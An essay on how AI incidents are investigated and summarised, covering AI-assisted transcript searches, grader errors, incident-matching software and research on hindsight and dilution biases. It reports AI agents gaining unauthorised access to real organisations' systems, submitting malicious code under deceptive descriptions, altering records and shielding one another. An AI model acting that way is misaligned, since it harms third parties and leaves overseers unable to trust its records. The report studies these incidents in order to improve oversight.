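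An earlier version of this check shows how much an AI search can miss. When the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, their AI agent searched them to find who wrote 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, and found three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. The first search had missed at least half of the matches, so the transcripts appeared to cover 20% of the attack instead of 40%. Both percentages are very rough because the sample was so small.

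No similar check existed for what an agent was trying to do. The investigators read extracts themselves, but the messages were hard to understand without a lot of context. False alarms were easy to find when a search returned few results. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten, of which only three to six were real. But to find the cases the model had missed, someone would have had to read the transcripts it had not flagged.

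### Searching for incidents nobody had reported

Anthropic was looking for a few serious incidents among a huge number of ordinary runs, without knowing how many there were. After its July search missed an incident, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

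Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the search would have found a fifth. If the search has a chance r of finding any one incident, and the chances are independent, the chance that it finds all four is

r⁴.

A search that catches half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so Anthropic's search is probably better than that. But a search that misses one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time.

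All four incidents also came from tests built by the same contractor, and Anthropic knew about them before it began the wider search. An unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find, and if the first stage missed one, Claude never reviewed it.

A more sensitive search would catch more incidents but also produce more false alarms. If Claude wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have to read 9,200 harmless ones.

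Anthropic also relied on AI models to grade the results of its experiments, because there were too many for staff to check them all. It had the most confidence in comparisons between groups graded in the same way. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of harmful actions but also labels 10% of harmless ones as harmful. If a model takes harmful actions in 10% of runs under one condition and 30% under another, the grader will report

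0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%

for the first and, by the same calculation, 34% for the second. The first figure is nearly double the true one, but the grader still correctly shows that the second condition is worse.

This works only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes under both conditions. A short account can easily keep the less reliable number, because a headline has room for "34% of runs" but rarely for the comparison. Anthropic advised readers to treat such single rates "with more caution".

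### Matching reports to known incidents

AI can be more dependable when it has a narrower job and a person makes the final decision. One such job is matching new reports to incidents already in the AI Incident Database. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software that ranks existing incidents by how closely they resemble a new report, so that an editor can start with the most likely matches.

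The best version used an embedding model, which does not write summaries. It turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for a report and an incident, their similarity is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Russo and colleagues worked with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and used 475 of the reports to test the software.

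| What the software compared | Right incident in the top three | Right incident in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Titles and descriptions, best embedding model | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Titles only, same model | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Titles and descriptions, older method based on shared words | 58.4% | 66.6% |

The right incident was missing from the top three for about nine of the 475 reports with full descriptions, and for about 108 with titles alone. But results were slightly better for short descriptions than for long ones, perhaps because long articles contain more irrelevant detail. Russo and colleagues ran all of this on a single ordinary workstation, so a database that depends on volunteers could probably afford it.

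Matching reports of an incident is easier than reconciling them. One incident in the database concerns a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 Amazon workers were treated; according to another, 24 were sent to hospital. The software can match the two reports, but someone still has to work out that the figures measure different things.

Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the results don't show whether the software can recognise a new incident, which editors also have to do. Two incidents from 2026 could be particularly hard to tell apart. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a test run by Irregular was mistakenly connected to the internet, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one. In a post quoted by Willison, OpenAI described nearly the same sequence of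 events when Irregular tested OpenAI's models. Software that looks for similar texts would probably rank the two as a close match, and an editor in a hurry might merge them. The database would then have one incident too few, and one company might escape notice.

### A news item written from a headline

Titles alone can also mislead an AI model that writes summaries. For example, a website might have a model write news items from headlines. Given only the title of Anthropic's July 30 post, the model might write, "Anthropic has launched a research programme on real-world security incidents."

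Anthropic titled its post "Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations". Someone who reads only the title could easily think that Anthropic was studying other people's incidents, because it presents the company as the investigator and doesn't identify who was at fault. Anthropic removes the ambiguity in the post's opening sentence by explaining that a Claude model reached the internet and "gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three different organizations".

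An item like the invented one would affect nearly every judgment a decision-maker must make. A reader would see nobody to blame, no cause to look for and nothing to fix at Anthropic, and might even think better of the company for doing the research. A fact-checker who compared the item only with Anthropic's title might not find much wrong with it, because Anthropic was investigating real-world incidents.

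A short account can include the missing fact. Willison (2026) published a short post on July 30 under Anthropic's title and explained in its opening lines that Anthropic had checked its own logs and found three incidents similar to OpenAI's. Willison had evidently read Anthropic's post, because he quoted several passages from it below the summary.

A person who saw only the title might make the same mistake as the model in the example, and a model that read the whole post would probably avoid it, so the example doesn't show that people summarise incidents better than AI does. Willison's post also simplified the incident. It described the attack on Hugging Face as the work of one model trying to get the test solutions, which was close to OpenAI's account at the time but turned out to be incomplete.

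Other mistakes are ones any hurried reader, human or AI, could make. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* got the order of events wrong. It reported that finding the four incidents "required scanning roughly 481 million transcripts", but Anthropic had found all four before that search began. A manager who believed the article might pay for bigger searches. The incident that Anthropic initially missed suggests that keeping a reliable list of the tests that can reach the internet would be a cheaper remedy.

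Researchers simplify their own results too. Russo and colleagues wrote that their software improved consistently as they trained it on more reports. In their figures, the share of reports for which the software ranked the right incident in its top three rose from 92.1% to 95.3% over five stages, but it fell to 88.3% at the third stage.

### Errors that a careful person would probably avoid

Wijk and colleagues thought that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would not have made most of their AI agents' errors. In one of their examples, an agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which a tired person might also do. Another agent reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. People sometimes misremember what they have read, but a researcher comparing two sets of documents would be much less likely to invent differences.

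The investigators were also concerned that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. During the attack, one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it replied that the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

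An investigator can follow Dekker's advice, work out why an action made sense at the time, and still reject the justification for it. The AI readers seem to have had trouble separating explanation from justification, which could lead to summaries that are too lenient towards the agents and make an incident look more like a misunderstanding than it was.

The second reader's answer also shows why asking the same model again may not help much. Suppose each reader has a 30% chance of missing that an action was malicious. Two people who judge independently will both miss it 9% of the time, but two copies of a model that fail on exactly the same cases will both miss it 30% of the time, and their agreement may make the investigators more confident.

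A model's reasoning can also mislead the AI that reviews it, and in the OpenAI incident, agents had altered some of the records that the AI readers used. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not fully rely on either the transcripts or the AI's account of them.

Another reason for caution was that about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that analysed the evidence. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have. They also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents helping each other might make the model more inclined to protect those agents. Investigators of a human accident would not normally ask a participant to summarise the evidence, but Wijk and colleagues relied on the model that OpenAI had given them.

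OpenAI's control of the model also made the analysis harder at first, because the filters that stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping hackers interfered with its reading of transcripts full of hacking. OpenAI gave the investigators access without these filters, and they described this access as crucial to their work. Without the developer's cooperation, an outside investigator might have the full record of an attack but be unable to use the best available model to read it.

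## Can an incident be summarised briefly without misleading the reader?

Even an investigator who can read the whole record has to shorten it for decision-makers. A longer account leaves out less but does not always lead to better judgments, because unimportant details can weaken the effect of important ones.

### When more detail makes judgment worse

In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones on people's judgments. People predicted high grades for a student described as studying 31 hours a week and low grades for one described as studying three. Both predictions moved towards the average when the description also included useless facts, such as the number of plants the student kept.

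In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) repeated the test with 160 students and told half of them to expect a recorded interview about their impressions. They told students to predict the average grade, 3.0 out of 4, if they found nothing useful in the description. The table shows how far the predictions were from that average. Each figure is based on 20 students.

| Students | Study hours only | Study hours and useless facts |
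|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Expecting an interview | 0.62 | 0.11 |

For students who expected an interview, the useless facts removed about four-fifths of the effect of study hours on their predictions. Their notes suggest they were trying too hard. One read that the student being described had never dated anyone for more than two months, took this as a sign of emotional instability, and predicted worse grades. These students also made more use of extra facts that were relevant. Expecting an interview made them use more of the description without making them better at choosing what to use. Officials who will have to defend a decision about an AI incident may likewise use more of the account they are given without choosing better.

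The effect also appears in problems with a correct answer. In a 1975 experiment, Shanteau drew beads from one of two boxes and asked people how likely it was that the beads came from box A. Box A was 70% white and 30% red, and box B was the reverse. Each white bead multiplies the odds of box A by 7/3 and each red bead divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the number of white and red beads matters.

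| Beads drawn so far | Correct chance of box A | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84% | 69% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84% | 64% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84% | 61% |

The two beads in each extra pair cancel each other out as evidence, but people became less sure with every pair. A writer could cut two findings that cancel out in the same way without changing what a perfectly rational reader would conclude, although the reader would no longer see how mixed the evidence was.

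Minor facts can make serious ones seem less serious, even when both are relevant. American drug advertisements list grave side effects like strokes alongside trivial ones like a dry mouth. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, played a real antidepressant advertisement to 804 people, half of whom heard a version with three seconds about minor side effects cut. Those who heard the shorter version judged the side effects more severe. The difference was small, averaging 0.29 standard deviations across this and similar experiments, and printing the serious side effects in larger red type removed it. A summary that lists a deleted user account beside a burst of harmless web traffic could likewise make the deletion seem less serious.

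*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to readers' assumption that a writer mentions only what is relevant. That assumption is usually sensible, so readers give an unnecessary fact in a short account more attention than it deserves. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that the effect can also reverse, depending on how well the irrelevant detail fits the reader's picture of the type of person described. A colourful detail about an AI agent that fits the story of a runaway machine might therefore make readers more confident.

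More information can raise confidence without improving accuracy. In 1973, Paul Slovic gave eight experienced horse-racing forecasters between 5 and 40 facts about past races. On average they predicted no better with 40 facts than with 5, but they became steadily more confident.

Length doesn't protect readers from hindsight bias either. Gordon's 2014 review of remedies, *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, cites a 1981 experiment by Donald Pennington in which a longer description of an event produced more hindsight bias than a shorter one. Gordon's explanation is that extra detail gives readers more material for a story in which the outcome looks inevitable. The result counts against the argument that shortening should make the bias worse, but it comes from only one experiment, and an account that restores the false alarms and dilemmas might affect readers differently from one that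 is merely longer.

### Asking how else it could have turned out

Most attempts to reduce hindsight bias in individual readers have failed. Gordon found no benefit from paying people for accuracy, warning them about the bias, letting them discuss the case as a group or giving them feedback. Having people think of outcomes that did not happen has worked most consistently.

In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff described scientific experiments to people and told some of them the results. Those people found the results less surprising than others who only considered them as possibilities. The difference shrank, but did not disappear, when the people told the results had to explain how the experiment could have turned out the other way. In 1988, Arkes and colleagues tried a similar method on clinicians, giving them a patient's symptoms and the correct diagnosis. Clinicians who had to give a reason for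 each candidate diagnosis, including the wrong ones, showed less hindsight bias than those who did not.

Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors were told to consider other outcomes, but the instruction did not reduce their hindsight bias. Gordon concludes that people have to list the alternatives. The list should be limited to two or three. In a 2002 experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, a short list reduced the bias and a long one increased it, probably because people who struggled to think of more alternatives decided that the real outcome had been hard to avoid.

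How much this helps is uncertain, partly because the size of the bias is uncertain. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a repeat of Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 people that found a bias of 0.40 standard deviations, close to the averages in the meta-analyses that Strohmaier and colleagues cite. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 work and only one success. Even a perfect remedy would change most readers' estimates only modestly.

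Outcome bias seems to be larger, so reducing it might help more. In 1997, Anderson and colleagues asked judges to assess an auditor who had failed to foresee a company's poor prospects. Listing other possible outcomes did not help the judges. Listing the people who would have suffered if the auditor had made the opposite mistake eliminated their outcome bias. This was one experiment, but writers can easily apply the idea. A summary of OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on July 7 could say who would have lost out from a longer pause, and how.

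In these experiments, people produced the alternatives themselves. A writer who supplies them saves readers time but may lose some of the benefit, so putting the question on the review form is probably safer. Teaching people about biases in general has a small effect. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of such training in education and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations. Gordon doubts that general training would reduce hindsight bias, because people are naturally reluctant to think about what else might have happened.

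### Keeping the outcome back

Reviewers cannot judge a decision by its result if they don't know the result. In Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment, people who knew about the flood were 33 percentage points more likely to think the city should have hired an operator. That gap gives a rough idea of how much hiding an outcome could change reviewers' judgments.

Gordon gives a second-hand account, from colleagues who had served in Israeli military intelligence, of a training exercise. Trainees read lightly disguised versions of the reports that were available before the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War, then estimate the chance of an attack. Year after year they fail to predict it, although many Israelis regard the war as a gross intelligence failure. OpenAI could easily run a similar exercise by showing outside engineers what its staff knew on July 7 and asking whether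 they would restart the tests. The engineers would probably guess that any decision under review had ended badly, so they would also need files on similar decisions that ended well.

Even a very short summary could include the result of such a review. An invented example is "Five of eight engineers who saw only the evidence from July 7 would also have restarted the tests." A real finding like this would help readers judge blame more than a paragraph of context would.

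Forensic scientists have developed a stricter procedure. In 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners themselves had declared a match years earlier, but told them the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Four of the five changed their conclusions. Dror and colleagues later proposed "linear sequential unmasking", in which an examiner records the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's print, and documents any later change to that record.

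Reviewers of an incident could likewise write down what the evidence supported at the time before learning the outcome, then note what they changed and why. The fingerprint experiment had a tiny sample, and it is better evidence of the danger of context than of the benefit of the procedure. The procedure would also help writers of accounts more than readers, since most readers already know the outcome from the news.

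Showing readers what the decision-maker saw may help even when they know the outcome. Caltech's *Reducing 20/20 Hindsight Bias* describes an experiment in which some people tried to make sense of blurry photographs and others evaluated how they did. Evaluators showed less hindsight bias when they looked at the same parts of the photographs as the people they were judging. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to list an incident's alerts as staff received them, including those that turned out to be irrelevant. More vivid reconstructions can increase the bias. Roese, Fessel and colleagues found in 2006 that an animation of a road accident more than doubled hindsight bias compared with text and a diagram.

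### Stating doubt and naming a rival cause

Words such as "probably" take up little space, but readers disagree about what they mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. In a 2014 study across 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted such phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their estimates improved when the numerical range appeared beside the words. An incident summary can use the same format, as in "probably (about 70%)", if someone has a basis for the number.

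Mentioning a second possible cause makes a summary longer, but research suggests it is worth a sentence. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky found that people predicted verdicts more accurately, and less confidently, after hearing both sides of a legal dispute than after hearing only one. The evidence for more elaborate methods is weaker. Some intelligence analysts use the "analysis of competing hypotheses", a grid that compares each piece of evidence with each explanation. Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested it on 50 analysts in 2019 and found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and signs that it could increase errors.

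Ezell and colleagues link each possible cause of an agent's failure to the information that could test it. A short summary can do a simpler version of this, for example by saying "the agent's logs, which the company has not released, would show which explanation is right". Readers then know that the cause is still unsettled and what information to ask for.

### Formats, corrections and access

Fixed fields make some omissions visible, because readers notice an empty box more easily than a missing sentence. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields, including a summary of up to 250 words. It adds fields for severity and cause, which Agarwal and Nene found missing from both the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. But fields also influence what the writer reports. The proposed classification offers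 four causes of failure and no option for an unknown cause, so the writer of an early report might have to guess. None of the 30 fields records how often the system had run without trouble. Agarwal and Nene derived the fields from existing databases, not from experiments with readers.

Links from each claim to its source let readers check an account, but few will click them. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues found in 2020 that about one in 300 views of a Wikipedia page led to a click on a reference. Links are more likely to help the journalists and assistants who write later accounts.

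A correction works better if it gives another cause to replace the mistaken one. In experiments published in 1994, Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Fewer did so when the messages included another cause, such as arson. Anthropic's September account gave new causes when it revised the July diagnosis. A dated note that only withdrew the July explanation would probably have left many readers believing it.

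Blameless reviews, which protect people who report a problem from punishment, have a good record of encouraging reports. Wei and Heim describe the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. NASA runs it on behalf of the aviation regulator. People trust NASA with their reports because it does not regulate airlines itself, and it can offer them anonymity and some protection from liability. This evidence concerns how to obtain reports, not how to shorten them. A blameless review can also obscure the fact that someone made a decision, for example by saying only that "a restart occurred". The writer can state the decision and the job of the person who made it while the organisation waives the penalty.

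The support for independent access to records comes from cases. For example, Wijk and colleagues published the agents' instructions, which OpenAI left out. Wei and Heim point out that the NTSB has no regulatory power and lets outside parties take part in its investigations. This encourages those parties to cooperate, because they gain access to information about the accident.

In the table below, "proven" means experiments have shown a benefit in at least one setting, and "plausible" means the evidence is indirect. "Customary" practices are common or often recommended, but no evidence shows that they improve readers' judgments.

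| Practice | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Listing two or three other outcomes | Proven, with a partial effect | A few minutes for each reviewer |
| Hiding the outcome from reviewers | Proven for judgments of blame | Somebody else has to prepare the files |
| Revealing evidence in a fixed order | Plausible | Slower reviews |
| Numbers beside words of probability | Proven for climate reports | False precision |
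| Naming a rival cause | Plausible | Space, and a weak rival may look strong |
| Fixed report fields | Customary | Writers may fill a box with a guess |
| Links from claims to sources | Customary | Time spent finding the exact passage |
| Corrections that supply a new cause | Proven for short, simple stories | Somebody has to keep following the incident |
| Blameless reviews | Plausible | Accountability needs a separate process |
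| Independent access to records | Plausible | Investigators' time and the risk of leaks |

### Two summaries of the same incident

Suppose that a housing association uses an AI agent to schedule boiler repairs. The record of an invented incident contains these facts:

- On a freezing night in January, the agent wrongly cancelled 140 visits. Staff restored 131 by noon, and nine households waited an extra day for heating.
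- A dispatcher had approved the cancellations on a screen that showed the number of changes but no addresses.
- Investigators think it about 70% likely that a software update led the agent to mistake the visits for duplicates. The alternative is an unclear instruction to "clear old visits". They have not yet rerun the agent to find out.
- The agent had run on 310 nights and made no other wrong cancellations. Less than five weeks earlier, it had once failed to send reminder texts.
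- The investigators recommend showing dispatchers each cancellation before they approve it, which would help under either explanation. The association has announced only that it will retrain dispatchers to check more carefully.

Each column of the table after the first, read from top to bottom, is an 80-word summary of that record. The first column names the judgment that each pair of sentences is likely to change.

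| Judgment | Misleading summary | Sound summary |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | An AI agent wrongly cancelled 140 boiler repairs at a housing association on a freezing January night, and some households had no heating. | An AI agent wrongly cancelled 140 boiler repairs at a housing association, and nine households waited an extra day for heating. |
| Blame | A dispatcher had approved all the cancellations without looking at a single address. | A dispatcher had approved the changes on a screen that did not list them. |
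| Cause | Investigators suspect that a software update led the agent to mistake the visits for duplicates. | The likeliest cause (about 70%) is a software update, but an unclear instruction might explain it, and nobody has tested either. |
| Frequency | It was the agent's second known fault in only five weeks. | The agent made no other wrong cancellations in 310 nights. |
| Fix | The association will retrain its dispatchers to check the agent's work more carefully before they approve any changes. | Showing dispatchers each cancellation before they approve it would help whichever cause is right. |

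Every sentence in the misleading summary is true, as in the museum example. The dispatcher looks careless only because the reader doesn't know there were no addresses to look at. The phrase "second known fault" groups a mass cancellation with some missing texts and leaves out the 310 nights. Retraining then seems the natural remedy, although the dispatchers would still have the same screen. Nobody has tested the two summaries on readers, so these effects are predictions from the experiments on wording, stories and blame.

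Even the sound summary leaves out the restored visits and the association's own plan. Its frequency figure is also imprecise, because one mass cancellation in 310 nights is compatible with a true rate between about one night in 56 and one in 12,000.

An editor with room for only 25 words could write: "An AI agent wrongly cancelled 140 boiler repairs, its only such error in 310 nights. Staff restored most visits. Investigators have not established the cause." This version omits the software update, which is safer than mentioning it without saying that its role is uncertain. It also omits the dispatcher, because there is no room to describe the dispatcher's screen.
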